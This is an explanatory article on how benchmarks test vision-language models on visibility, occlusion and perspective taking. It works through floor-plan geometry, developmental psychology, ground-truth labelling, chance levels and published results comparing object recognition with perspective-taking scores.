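# Visibility, Occlusion and Viewpoint in Tests of Vision-Language Models

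## What is a viewpoint-dependent question, and how does it differ from recognising objects?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen, it can list the kettle, the mugs and the toaster and answer questions about them. Most VLMs combine a language model with an image encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features. Developers train the combination on very large collections of images and captions from the web. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ViewSpatial-Bench* that this material carries little three-dimensional information. Captions usually name what is in the picture and seldom mention what someone on the far side of the room could see.

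That gap matters most in embodied settings, where a robot, or a simulated agent in a rendered building, has a camera that moves with its body. Besides identifying objects, the agent has to work out which ones it can see from where it stands, which ones are behind something else, and what a person across the room can see. Researchers have built benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to test VLMs on these abilities.

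A viewpoint-dependent question, or *viewpoint-conditioned question*, is one whose correct answer can change when only the observer's viewpoint changes. "How many of the things in this room can you see from the door?" is viewpoint-dependent, but "What is in this room?" is not, because the room's contents are the same from every viewpoint. A *viewpoint* is a position and a viewing direction; engineers also call a camera's viewpoint its pose. The *field of view* is the region of space an observer could see from that viewpoint if nothing blocked the view. *Occlusion* occurs when a nearer object (the occluder) hides all or part of another (the target).

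### A worked example on a floor plan

On the plan of an example room, distances are in metres, x runs east and y runs north. A camera at (0, 0) faces north with a 90-degree field of view, which extends 45 degrees either side of north. A tall, opaque screen runs from (−0.8, 1) to (0, 1). The room also holds a box at (−0.5, 2), a mug at (0.6, 2.5) and a lamp at (4, 1), all small enough to treat as points.

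Whether an object is visible depends on two checks. The field-of-view check uses the object's forward distance *f* and sideways distance *s* from the observer, with rightward counted as positive. With a 90-degree field of view, the object is inside when *f* is positive and the absolute value of *s* is no larger than *f*. For the camera, *f* is y and *s* is x. The box (*f* = 2, *s* = −0.5) and the mug (*f* = 2.5, *s* = 0.6) are inside. The lamp (*f* = 1, *s* = 4) is outside because it lies about 76 degrees to the right.

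The screen hides a remaining object if the straight line from the camera to that object crosses the screen. The line to the box reaches y = 1 at x = −0.25, which is within the screen's span, so the screen hides the box. The line to the mug reaches y = 1 at x = 0.24, which is beyond the screen's right-hand end. Of the three objects, only the mug appears in the camera's image.

Now suppose an observer at (0, 4) faces south with the same field of view. Forward is now south and right is west, so *f* becomes 4 − y and *s* becomes −x. The box has *f* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, a little to the right. The mug has *f* = 1.5 and *s* = −0.6, to the left. The lamp, with *f* = 3 and *s* = −4, is still out of view. From this side, the screen is behind both the box and the mug, so it blocks neither.

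| | Camera at (0, 0), facing north | Observer at (0, 4), facing south |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the room | box, mug, lamp | box, mug, lamp |
| Box | behind the screen | visible |
| Mug | visible, on the right | visible, on the left |
| Lamp | outside the field of view | outside the field of view |
| How many of the three are visible | 1 | 2 |
| Nearer of box and mug | box | mug |

Object recognition supplies only a list of the objects in the room, and that list is the same in both columns. The number of visible objects, their left-right relation and even their order in depth change with the viewpoint, although the furniture stays in place.

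Suppose a model receives the plan and the question "How many of the three objects can the observer at (0, 4) see?" The correct answer is two. A model might answer three if it ignored visibility and counted every object. An answer of one matches the camera's view. This is an *egocentric error*, an answer that is right for the camera but wrong for the observer named in the question. Saying that the mug is on this observer's right would be another egocentric error. A single answer of one might be a geometry mistake, so establishing a bias towards the camera requires repeated egocentric errors across many scenes.

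The lamp and the box are both missing from the camera's image, but different movements bring them into view. Turning the camera 45 degrees to the right reveals the lamp beside the mug. Turning cannot reveal the box, because the screen blocks the line from the camera to it, so the camera has to change position. If it moves 1.5 metres west, still facing north, the box appears but the screen now hides the mug. The image shows one object before this move and a different one after it, so a model that failed to account for the move would still get full marks on a benchmark that tested only the number of visible objects.

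Real objects have width, so a screen may hide only half of a mug, and benchmarks often measure visibility in pixels for this reason. This doesn't change the structure of the problem. In a visibility task from *SpatialToM* (2026), the model sees one agent's image, in which it can identify all four candidate objects, and must pick the one that a second agent can see, given that agent's pose, field of view and any obstacles. Naming the objects does not help the model answer. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes a related task in which the model gets a top-down map with a marked path and must say which object an agent halfway along the path would see on a given side. In some versions, the model also gets the forward views from both ends of the path, and the researchers removed questions that could be answered from those views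 alone.

### Two levels of perspective taking

The ideas behind these tests come from research on children. In 1948, Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder published their work on how children represent space. The research had begun in the mid-1930s and included thousands of interviews, according to the Centre Jean Piaget's page for *La représentation de l'espace chez l'enfant* (2024). Their best-known test is the three mountains task. A child faced a model of three mountains, about a metre square, while a doll was moved to different places around it. The child had to show the doll's view by pointing, choosing among pictures or rebuilding it with boxes. The youngest children who understood the task gave their own view wherever the doll stood. Piaget called this egocentrism, which gives the egocentric error its name. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues,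 2024) gives the usual timetable: at about four, children pick the picture that matches their own view; by six, they begin to allow for other viewpoints; by seven or eight, they can generally identify another person's view reliably.

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues divided perspective taking into two levels. **Level 1 perspective taking** is judging whether another observer can see an object. **Level 2 perspective taking** is judging how a scene looks to another observer, such as what lies on that observer's left. *Perspective-Taking and its Foundation in Joint Attention* (Moll and Meltzoff, 2011) reviews the experiments. In the Level 1 test, an adult showed a child both sides of a card, then held it between them so that, for example, the child saw a dog and the adult saw a cat. Most children aged two and a half or older could say what each of them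 saw. In the Level 2 test, the child looked at a picture of a turtle lying flat on a table, with the adult sitting opposite. Children younger than about four and a half did not understand that when they saw the turtle the right way up, the adult saw it upside down.

On the floor plan, "Can the observer at (0, 4) see the box?" is a Level 1 question, and "Is the mug on that observer's left?" is a Level 2 question. Counting the objects an observer can see is also Level 1. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* (Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues, 2013) lists brain-imaging studies in which adults reported how many objects a figure in the scene could see, with "how many do you see?" as the control.

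The ages are less firm than the two-level scheme suggests. Moll and Meltzoff argue that the three mountains task has led researchers to underestimate children, partly because the display is so complicated. In their experiment, a child saw two identical blue objects, one of which looked green to an adult who saw it through a yellow filter. When the adult asked for the green one, three-year-olds chose correctly. They conclude that children can take another person's view well before they can consider two conflicting views of the same thing together, as the turtle question requires. Level 1 tasks also vary in difficulty. Children of two and a half could hide a toy from an adult by putting it behind a barrier, but only those of three and over could do so by placing the barrier in front of a toy the adult could already see. Whether a child or a model passes therefore depends on the particular task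 as well as on the ability being tested.

Adults pass both kinds of test easily, but for some judgements they take longer the more the other person's viewpoint differs from their own. Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), in *Similarities and differences in visual and spatial perspective-taking processes*, showed 64 students pictures of a figure in a room with a numeral on a cube. The angle between the figure's viewing direction and the student's was 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees. One group judged whether the figure could see the numeral, and another judged which numeral it was to him (a 6 from one side is a 9 from the other). A third group judged whether the numeral was in front of or behind him, and a fourth whether it was to his left or right. Response times rose steadily with the angle for judgements of the numeral's appearance and of left and right, but not for judgements of whether he could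 see it or whether it was in front of or behind him. In a second experiment with 32 students, the angle made some difference to the Level 1 judgements, but there was no steady rise, and people did best at 60 and 120 degrees.

The usual explanation is that people answer the two kinds of question differently. To judge whether someone can see a thing, they trace a line from that person to the thing, regardless of which way they themselves are facing. To judge left and right, they imagine turning to face the same way as the other person, which takes longer when the turn is bigger. A companion paper by the same team, Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*, supports the idea of an imagined turn. Participants swivelled their bodies about 60 degrees to one side or the other while a chin rest kept their view of the screen constant.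 Body position affected the difficulty of judging left and right more than the difficulty of judging how a numeral looked to someone else, though it affected both.

Two qualifications matter for tests of models. First, an unseen numeral in the numeral experiments was behind the figure's back, so those trials tested facing direction, like the lamp in the floor plan, and had no equivalent of the screen. An earlier experiment that the team built on did place small screens among objects on a table, with a doll as observer, and visibility judgements there also showed no steady rise with angle. Second, a Level 2 problem can be solved without rotating anything. When two people are face to face, swapping left and right always gives the correct answer. The swap works for the observer at (0, 4), who faces the camera. If the observer moves to (4, 2) and faces west, the mug is on the right, as it is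 for the camera, and swapping gives the wrong answer. A model could therefore pass a test that uses only opposite viewpoints by swapping left and right, without having a general ability to take other viewpoints.

### Why a robot needs both

Li and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a robot, "Can you pass the mug on my right?" To interpret "right", the robot needs a frame of reference, a set of axes that defines directions. "North of the screen" uses fixed axes, "to the right in the picture" uses the viewer's, and "on my right" uses the speaker's. If the robot uses its own axes instead of the speaker's, it will often reach the wrong way.

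The floor plan can show how this goes wrong if the robot is where the camera is, the person is at (0, 4), and a second mug replaces the box. The person asks for the mug on their right, which is the one behind the screen. The robot can see only one mug, which is on its own right. That mug appears to fit the request, so the robot has no reason to look further and brings the wrong one. To avoid this, it needs Level 2 to work out that the person's right is its own left. It also has to recognise that the person may see a mug that it cannot.

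A question about left and right can also depend on what the speaker can see. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, consider the request "Can you pass me the jar on the left?" Level 1 rules out any jar that only the listener can see, however far to the left it stands, and Level 2 then determines which of the remaining jars is on the speaker's left. Roboticists had adopted the same division before VLMs came into wide use. *Perspective-corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes both levels as abilities a robot should have.

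Trials with physical robots have produced related mistakes. *HEIR* (2026) reports errors made when a robot's planning system had no access to the person's view or gaze. In one case, a glasses case and a bottle of water were on the same table when a participant said "bring me that thing", and the robot picked up the wrong one. In other cases, the object was outside the robot's view. These are individual observations, so they illustrate the kind of error but don't show how common it is.

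### From children to models

Researchers have applied the psychological tests to VLMs fairly directly. In *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (2024), Leonard, Woodard and Murray gave OpenAI's GPT-4o pictures of a figure and a cube from eight angles, with separate Level 1 and Level 2 questions. Gao and colleagues replaced the mountains with groups of three or four cans and kept the doll. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model has to say what a toy monkey sees on a card, which requires working out how the card looks after a half-turn.

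A child who fails the turtle question can usually still recognise a turtle, but whether a model can recognise the object has to be checked. Prunty and colleagues show models a figure from above, with a symbol such as a 6 or a 9 on the floor. Before asking what the figure sees, they ask which symbol is in the image and what colour the wall in front of the figure is. A model that misreads the symbol has a recognition problem, while one that names the wrong wall has not worked out which way the figure is facing, and that error is enough to make it get left and right wrong. In pilot runs, models misjudged the figure's direction often enough that the researchers drew an arrow on it to mark its line of sight.

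## How do benchmarks establish the correct answer?

The answer that a benchmark treats as correct is its *ground truth*. On the floor plan, two short calculations established what each observer could see, but a benchmark needs equally reliable answers for hundreds or thousands of realistic images. Hidden objects make these answers hard to establish because the image alone doesn't show what is behind the sofa. Many researchers therefore build the room in a simulator, a program that holds a 3D model of a scene and can draw it from any position.

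### Labelling visibility in a simulator

*SpatialToM* uses VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished homes in which characters walk about, open cupboards and move things. In its visibility tasks, the labels come from the camera of the second agent, whose view the model has to infer. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers choose objects and surfaces from the simulator's scene graph, a record of everything in the home and how it is arranged. They place the objects and check the simulator's records to confirm the layout.
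2. They give each agent a known position and viewing direction, and the simulator renders the image from there.
3. Along with the colour image, the simulator produces an *instance mask*, which records the object that each pixel belongs to, and a depth map, which records how far away the surface at each pixel is.
4. A program combines the mask, the depth map and the camera's geometry to label each object as visible, blocked inside the field of view, or outside it.

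An object is visible if the second agent's mask contains a connected region of its pixels. If the mask contains none of its pixels, the program works out where the object would appear in the image. If that place is beyond the edge of the image, the object is out of view. If that place is inside the image and the depth map shows a nearer surface there, the object is blocked.

Suppose the camera on the floor plan has a 90-degree field of view and produces an image 640 pixels wide. An object then appears 320 × *s*/*f* pixels from the centre, where *s* and *f* are its sideways and forward distances. The box (*s* = −0.5, *f* = 2) should appear 80 pixels left of centre. The depth map gives 1 metre there, the distance of the screen, but the box is 2 metres away, so the screen blocks it. The mug should appear 77 pixels right of centre, where the depth is 2.5 metres. This matches the mug's distance,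 so the mug is visible. The lamp would be 1,280 pixels right of centre, but the image ends at 320, so the lamp is out of view.

If the corner of a book shows as only a few pixels beside a table leg, a program could reasonably count the book as seen or unseen. *SpatialToM* avoids such cases by using an object as a "not visible" option only if the second agent's image contains no pixels that belong to it or might belong to it. This makes the labels more reliable, but the scores mostly measure performance on clear cases, not borderline ones.

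The first agent's images show every candidate object clearly so that the model has a way to reach the correct answer. When a question covers a series of images, the labels are based only on the moments shown, so an object that the second agent saw only between two images doesn't count as seen. People also reviewed samples of the questions, and the researchers revised layouts, camera views and wording in response.

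Other simulator benchmarks define visibility differently. *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?* (2025) describes a set of more than 38,000 questions about pairs of views, in which an object counts as visible if it fills a minimum share of the image. This rule favours large and near objects. If the minimum were 1,500 pixels, for example, a fully exposed mug covering 400 pixels would fail, while a sofa that covers 20,000 pixels when unobstructed would pass even with nine-tenths of it hidden.

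### How much of an object has to show

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed to measure occlusion itself in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, because their benchmark, SpatialUncertain, tests whether models stop answering as an object disappears from view. They generate rooms with Holodeck, a system in which a language model plans the furniture, and render them in the simulator AI2-THOR. In each room they choose a target that is the only object of its kind, so that a phrase like "the ottoman" is unambiguous. They then place an occluder on the line between the camera and the target.

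The simulator renders the scene twice from the same camera, once with the occluder and once with the occluder hidden. The *visible fraction* compares the two masks:

visible fraction = target's pixels with the occluder present ÷ target's pixels with the occluder hidden

If an ottoman covers 3,000 pixels when the occluder is hidden and 120 when it is present, its visible fraction is 120/3,000 = 0.04. The researchers count anything below 0.05 as full occlusion, so they label the ottoman fully occluded even though a small part of it is still visible.

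The label determines the correct answer. Under full occlusion, a model should still say whether the ottoman is visible, but it should answer "Cannot determine" to questions about the ottoman's position, depth or size. If 180 pixels had remained visible, the fraction would have been 0.06 and the label would have been partial occlusion. Human reviewers would then have decided whether the view still supported an answer, so a difference of 60 pixels can determine whether "left of the table" is correct.

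Zhang and colleagues justify the cut-off by noting that targets below 5% are typically no longer identifiable. This is plausible on average, but the fraction does not measure absolute size. If a bookcase would fill 60,000 pixels when fully visible, 4% of it is 2,400 pixels, perhaps enough to recognise a row of books, whereas 6% of a cup that would fill 500 pixels is only 30 pixels.

The measure also isolates the effect of one occluder. Suppose the ottoman would cover 6,000 pixels in an empty room, but a coffee table hides half of it in both renderings. If 240 pixels remain visible once the occluder is in place, the visible fraction is 240/3,000 = 0.08, which counts as partial occlusion. Measured against the whole ottoman, it would be 0.04. The measure suits an experiment on a single occluder, but it doesn't give the share of the whole object that is visible.

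Seven human reviewers checked the generated scenes for both parts of the benchmark and removed about a third of them. They could discard a scene or a question but not change a label, which always came from the geometry. The final set contains 618 partial and 434 full occlusions.

### When everything is visible but the image misleads

An object in full view can still give a false impression of its size. The second part of SpatialUncertain covers this case with pairs of objects of the same category, such as two chairs, and asks which is physically wider or taller. The calculation uses the pinhole camera formula, which for a length facing the camera is:

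pixel length = focal length × physical size ÷ distance

The focal length, in pixels, describes how strongly the camera magnifies. With a focal length of 600, a chair 0.5 metres wide at a distance of 1.5 metres spans 600 × 0.5/1.5 = 200 pixels, and a chair 0.6 metres wide at 3 metres spans 600 × 0.6/3 = 120. The *projected-size ratio* is the pixel length of the physically smaller object divided by that of the larger one, here 200/120 = 1.67. A ratio above 1 means that the image reverses the true size order, and a higher ratio means a stronger conflict. If both chairs were 2 metres away, they would span 150 and 180 pixels, the ratio would be 0.83, and the image would show the true order.

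The correct answer always depends on true size, so here it is the chair that looks smaller. Zhang and colleagues treat "Cannot determine" differently here than under full occlusion, because a single image may contain enough clues to recover true size, for instance when both objects stand on the same floor. They count abstention neither as correct nor as an error caused by appearance, and report it separately.

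### Answers for photographs and generated images

Simulated rooms lack some of the clutter, lighting and variety of real ones, but researchers can also arrange and photograph real scenes. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) contains 100 families of questions built from smartphone photographs taken in and around a university campus. Each family has a base photograph and a second one taken after a single physical change, such as moving an occluder or bringing an object into the frame. It also has two versions of the question, and the second reverses the claim. In one family, the question is whether a laundry basket is visible. Only the second photograph shows it, so the answer changes from false to true while almost everything else stays the same.

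A photographer who stages a scene knows whether an object is hidden behind the occluder. But staged photographs come without masks, so nobody can use them to measure what fraction of an object is visible. Tripathi's standard is whether "a careful human would answer yes" with reasonable confidence. This works well for a basket outside the frame, but is less exact for questions such as whether a room number is "clearly visible".

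The correct answer for a staged scene can also come from a rule. In the toy-monkey test from *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, the answer is the text on the card rotated by 180 degrees, so "81" becomes "18" and "nod" becomes "pou". This rule gives every item one answer without human judgement, but it must also fit the scene. The rotated text is what someone opposite would see if the card lay flat, but in the photographs the card stands upright with the monkey behind it.

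*Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels for photographs of staged scenes. Its 144 images show nine pairs of a toy figure and an object, each with four object positions, two directions for the figure to face and two camera angles. Three research assistants answered every question independently and initially agreed more than 99% of the time. Agreement is easier to reach here because the scenes contain no occlusion, so whether the figure can see the object depends only on which way the figure faces. These labels therefore provide no evidence about objects behind other objects.

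Human annotators have a harder task in places they did not arrange. *E3VS-Bench* (Sakamoto, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) used 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns images of a real place into a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. A VLM proposed 27,877 questions, such as one about the label on an egg carton. Annotators then removed ambiguous questions, corrected wrong answers and marked the viewpoints from which a person could answer. Another annotator checked those marks. The marked viewpoints became goals, and the benchmark started the search from viewpoints where a person could not answer. The human work took about 1,120 hours.

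This procedure shows that a person can find the answer from the goal position, which is strong evidence about anything the reconstruction contains. It cannot settle what was inside a closed drawer or in a corner the original camera never captured. The researchers also removed questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without an image or from the starting view, so which 2,014 episodes remain depends partly on that model's abilities.

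A benchmark's images and its answers can come from different sources. *MaRiO* (Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues, 2026) combined 913 sets of real images, including frames from house-tour videos, with 767 sets from simulators, but people wrote the answers for both. Human test-takers scored 77.8% on the occlusion questions, compared with 26.5% for random choice. That score doesn't show how many of the answers marked wrong were test-takers' mistakes and how many were due to doubtful labels. With an ordinary photograph, an annotator can infer that a chair continues behind a table, but cannot confirm that a second chair is hidden there unless another view shows it.

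Software can also estimate the 3D geometry of a scene from ordinary photographs and calculate the answers from that estimate. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), which asks about hypothetical changes to objects, produced 1,172 candidate questions this way. Checks found both the question and the answer correct in 758 of them, or 64.7%. The final benchmark has 1,003 questions because it also includes those whose answers the researchers corrected. Answers calculated from an estimated 3D scene therefore need more checking than those calculated from a simulator's records.

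Image generators offer the weakest basis for questions about hidden objects, because a generator that works from a text description produces a picture with no underlying 3D scene. *Predicting Camera Pose from Perspective Descriptions for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) discusses such generators as a way to give models new views of a scene, and notes that they give no explicit control over the camera and may not keep the scene consistent when the viewpoint changes. The same limits apply to test images. If a prompt requests a cat behind a sofa and the picture shows only the sofa, there is no stored scene in which to check for the cat. A person can label what appears in the picture, but generating a second picture from "behind the sofa" could not confirm the answer, because the two pictures would not come from the same 3D scene.

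A benchmark can detect some errors without an answer key. Zhang and colleagues took or collected photos of pairs of real household objects from two viewpoints, each nearer to a different object, and asked models the same question about physical size for both views. Sizes don't change when the camera moves, so if a model names different objects as the larger one, at least one answer must be wrong. This method gives only a minimum number of errors, because a model can also give the same wrong answer both times.

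### Answer formats and the chance level

A benchmark's response format determines how easily a model can reach the correct answer by luck. The *chance level* is the score expected from random guessing among the permitted answers. *Seeing Through Their Eyes* (2024), which used toy-brick scenes, offered two options per question, so its chance level is 50%. Góral and colleagues asked for free text, but a model can still guess because their questions name the possible directions, and some items accept two of them as correct.

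| Response format | Example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | *Seeing Through Their Eyes* | 50% |
| True, false or abstain | Tripathi | 33% of answers correct |
| Free text naming front, back, left or right | Góral and colleagues | 32%, since some items accept two directions |
| Four options | *SpatialToM*, visibility tasks | 25% |
| Eight options | *SpatialToM*, what another agent has observed | 12.5% |
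| Exact set chosen from four statements | *SpatialToM*, beliefs inferred from actions | about 6% (1 of 16 possible sets) |
| Exact set chosen from six cabinets | *SpatialToM*, what one agent thinks another knows | about 1.6% (1 of 64 possible sets) |

Exact set match gives no partial credit. If the correct set is A and C, both "A" and "A, B and C" score zero. This makes correct guesses rare, but an answer with one small error scores the same as one that is entirely wrong. *SpatialToM* averages its 14 tasks with equal weight, and random guessing would give an average of about 20%. Chance levels differ by task, so a score of 30% would mean little on the three-option task but a good deal on the cabinet task.

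A model that ignores the image can sometimes score higher by always giving the same answer than by guessing at random. In the scenes by Góral and colleagues, the figure faces either towards the object or away from it, and "front" is an accepted answer for half of the items about where the object is from the figure's position. A model that always wrote "front" would score 50% on those items, well above the 32% in the table. Their scoring divides the number of correct directions in an answer by the number of directions given, so "northeast" earns 0.5 when the accepted answer is north. An answer that names only one of two accepted directions still gets full marks.

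Wrong options can also lower a model's score below chance. Each question in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* offers the correct answer, the camera's own view, a string that resembles the correct answer and an unrelated string. The researchers put the four options in 12 different orders to cancel any preference for a position. A model that always chooses the camera's view scores zero. Random guessing scores 25%, and most of the 103 models scored lower than that, which points to a systematic error rather than guessing.

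A benchmark that allows models to abstain needs a score for abstention. In Tripathi's benchmark, models answer "visibly true", "visibly false" or "abstain" and state a confidence between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores the stated confidence, an abstention scores 0.25 and a wrong answer scores 0. In the paper's worked example, a model answers one item correctly with confidence 0.85, abstains on another and gets a third wrong, for an average of (0.85 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.367.

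If a model has a probability *p* of being right and honestly reports *p* as its confidence, its expected score from answering is *p* × *p*, so abstaining is better whenever *p* is below one half. If the model always claims full confidence, its expected score is *p*, because a wrong answer gets the same score at any stated confidence. The correct answer on the scored items is always true or false, so the likelier of the two has at least an even chance of being right, and a model that always claims full confidence never gains by abstaining. The prompt explains the scoring, so a model has the information to exploit it.

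The balance of answers also affects scores. Two of the three scored items in each family are true, so answering "visibly true" every time with full confidence would earn 0.667. Choosing among the three responses at random with full confidence would earn about 0.417. Tripathi's separate flip rate detects constant answering. It considers only families in which the model correctly answers the base item, which is false, and measures how often the model also gets the edited versions right.

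Zhang and colleagues report answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because a model that always chose "Cannot determine" would get every unanswerable question right and every answerable one wrong. In their two-stage test, a model either answers a question about size, or abstains and then chooses the most useful of five other views. A model guessing at random has a 25% chance of answering correctly and a 25% chance of abstaining, followed by a 20% chance of choosing the right view. The chance level is therefore 25% + 25% × 20% = 30%.

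The score expected from guessing can't be calculated this way for open answers, which have no fixed list of options. In *E3VS-Bench*, GPT-5.1 grades each free-text answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the reference answer, using the tested model's final view and an image from a goal position. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate what guessing can achieve by giving models the questions without any image. Zhang and colleagues did the same with multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "Cannot determine" on 49.3% of the fully occluded cases in a sample without the image and 56.0% with it, so most of its apparent caution on these cases did not depend on the image.

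## Does recognising the objects in a scene predict knowing who can see them?

Recognising the objects in a scene only weakly predicts knowing who can see them, according to tests that ask about both in the same image. The most detailed of these is Isle-Brick-V2, the set of toy-figure photographs that Góral and colleagues labelled by hand. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered every question about what was in the scenes, but scored 59.0% on where the object lay from the figure's point of view.

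### Seven questions about one photograph

Each of the 144 photographs shows one figure and one object, such as a dog, a goblet or a chair. The researchers asked the same seven questions about every photograph. Three concern what is in the scene, two concern directions on a compass with north at the top of the picture, and two concern the figure's own view. The first version of the study tested five models, with these scores in per cent:

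| Question | GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Llama 3.2 11B (Dec 2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet (Feb 2024) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many objects are there? | 100 | 95.8 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 96.5 | 33 |
| How many figures are there? | 100 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 33 |
| Are they on the same surface? | 100 | 95.8 | 100 | 82.6 | 96.5 | 50 |
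| In which compass direction is the object from the figure? | 98.6 | 89.9 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 34 |
| In which compass direction does the figure face? | 72.9 | 55.6 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 29.9 | 29 |
| Does the figure see the object? (Level 1) | 87.5 | 56.2 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 50 |
| Where is the object from the figure's perspective? (Level 2) | 59.0 | 35.1 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 34.0 | 32 |

Suppose one photograph shows a dog to the west of a figure that faces east. The dog is behind the figure, so the figure cannot see it. In a second photograph, the figure faces west and sees the dog in front of it. The number of objects and the dog's compass direction stay the same. Only the figure's facing direction and the two answers about its view change. A model that could not make out the dog would struggle to give its compass direction. If a model gets that direction right but the figure's view wrong, it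 must be having trouble either telling which way the figure faces or working out what follows from that.

These scenes contain no obstacles, so the figure sees the object exactly when the object lies in the direction the figure faces. The answers about the figure's view therefore follow from the two compass answers. When a model gets the final answer wrong, its other answers about the same image show which of the facts it needed it had right. The researchers cleared the conversation between questions so that one answer could not influence the next. They limited each answer to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for written reasoning.

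The three scene questions are a weaker control than their scores suggest. For all 144 photographs the correct answers are one object, one figure and "yes", so a model could score 100% without using the image. The object's compass direction is a better check because the answer varies and a model has to locate both the figure and the object. Even the weakest of the five models scored 79.9% on it.

### How low the perspective scores are

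A later version of the study added four models, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google released in September 2025. It scored 100% on the scene questions, 59.0% on whether the figure sees the object and 39.6% on where the object is from the figure's viewpoint. Although it was designed for robots and was a year newer than the GPT-4o version tested, it did worse than GPT-4o on both perspective questions. With 144 photographs, the margin of error on these perspective scores is about 8 percentage points either way, so 39.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

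Góral and colleagues compare the perspective scores with a random baseline of 41.1%, the average of 50% for the yes-or-no question and about 32% for the direction question. Averaged the same way, GPT-4o scores 73.3%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 49.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45.7%. The other three models in the table score just below the baseline. On the direction question, GPT-4o was the only one of the six to beat the 50% that a model would get by always answering "front".

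The scoring rule deducts marks for each wrong direction added to an answer, so it affects some models more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named two directions in 68 of its 144 answers about the figure's perspective, compared with 10 for GPT-4o, so it lost more marks for hedging. The researchers tried other ways of giving partial credit, including one that also penalises omissions, and got similar results.

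Claude 3 Sonnet scored below chance on the visibility question, at 38.9%, but this score reflects refusals and recognition errors as well as failures of perspective taking. In 45 of the 144 cases, the model either objected that a toy cannot really see or misidentified the object, for instance by mistaking the dog for a weapon. If all 45 scored zero, the model was right in 56 of the other 99 cases, or 57%.

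### Reading which way the figure faces

Scores in the table drop most between locating the object and saying which way the figure faces. Several models showed a *directional bias*, meaning they tended to give certain compass directions whatever the picture showed. GPT-4 Turbo answered only "east" or "south". Because "south" was acceptable for 42% of the photographs, a model that always gave that answer would have matched GPT-4 Turbo and beaten Llama 3.2 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

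Góral and colleagues tried to remove GPT-4 Turbo's bias by changing the images and the prompt:

- They removed the objects, leaving only the figure. The model still answered "east" for 31 of 36 images.
- They enlarged the figure by 10%, 30% and 50%. Scores stayed between 42% and 47%, and "east" remained the usual answer.
- They printed N, E, S and W on the pictures. The model still chose "east" in 27 of 36 trials.
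- They replaced the toy with a real person in eight photographs. The model answered "east" for all eight.
- They listed the four directions in all 24 possible orders. "East" was the most probable answer in 18 of them. In the six orders that began with "east", the model gave "south" a similarly high probability.

The enlarged images make it unlikely that the figure was too small to read, and the printed letters make confusion about north an unlikely cause. The effect of word order suggests that the bias comes partly from the language side of the model. However, these experiments tested a single model from April 2024, so other models' errors may have a different source.

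Góral and colleagues tested whether models fail the visibility question only because they misread which way the figure is facing. They repeated the question for all 144 photographs with the correct direction written in the prompt, so the model had only to locate the object and compare two directions. GPT-4 Turbo could locate the object 83% of the time, so if misreading the direction were its only problem, its visibility score should have risen from 49% to about 83%. The hint improved scores only marginally across the models, so misreading the direction does not fully explain their errors.

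A model can also represent how far a figure is turned and still fail questions about the figure's perspective. In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023. Some of its internal units responded differently depending on how far a pictured figure was turned from the camera's viewpoint. But on the same pictures, the model answered every perspective question correctly when the figure's view was aligned with the camera's and none correctly when it was not.

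Newer models can also misread where an observer is looking. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed a person at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects. The models had to choose the object from a list of names. When the person's head was free to turn naturally, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 64% with two objects, 46% with three and 31% with four, while guessing would give 50%, 33% and 25%. People scored 94%, 88% and 76% on similar photographs.

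The researchers checked whether weak object recognition could explain this gap. A separate model used for annotation put a named object in the wrong place in only 25 of 8,000 cases, which suggests that the objects were easy to find. Listing the objects from left to right in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Sharper images did not improve its accuracy, and people had managed with the low-resolution ones. In photographs where a person's head pointed at one object and their eyes at another, GPT-5.2 chose the object in line with the head more often than the one the person was looking at. The model could recognise the objects and the person but used the wrong cue to connect them. This failure to perceive gaze would produce wrong answers about what the person sees even if the model's subsequent reasoning were perfect.

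### The earlier comparison of 12 models

*Seeing Through Their Eyes*, an earlier study by most of the Isle-Brick-V2 team, also compared recognition with perspective taking. It introduced two datasets with a total of 230 image-question pairs. Isle-Bricks shows toy figures with objects and, in some scenes, a wardrobe that may block the view. Its perspective question is whether a particular figure can see, for example, the cat, and its control question is whether the cat is in the image. Isle-Dots shows a man in a room with coloured shapes on the walls. The model has to say how many red dots he can see or, as a control, how many there are in the picture.

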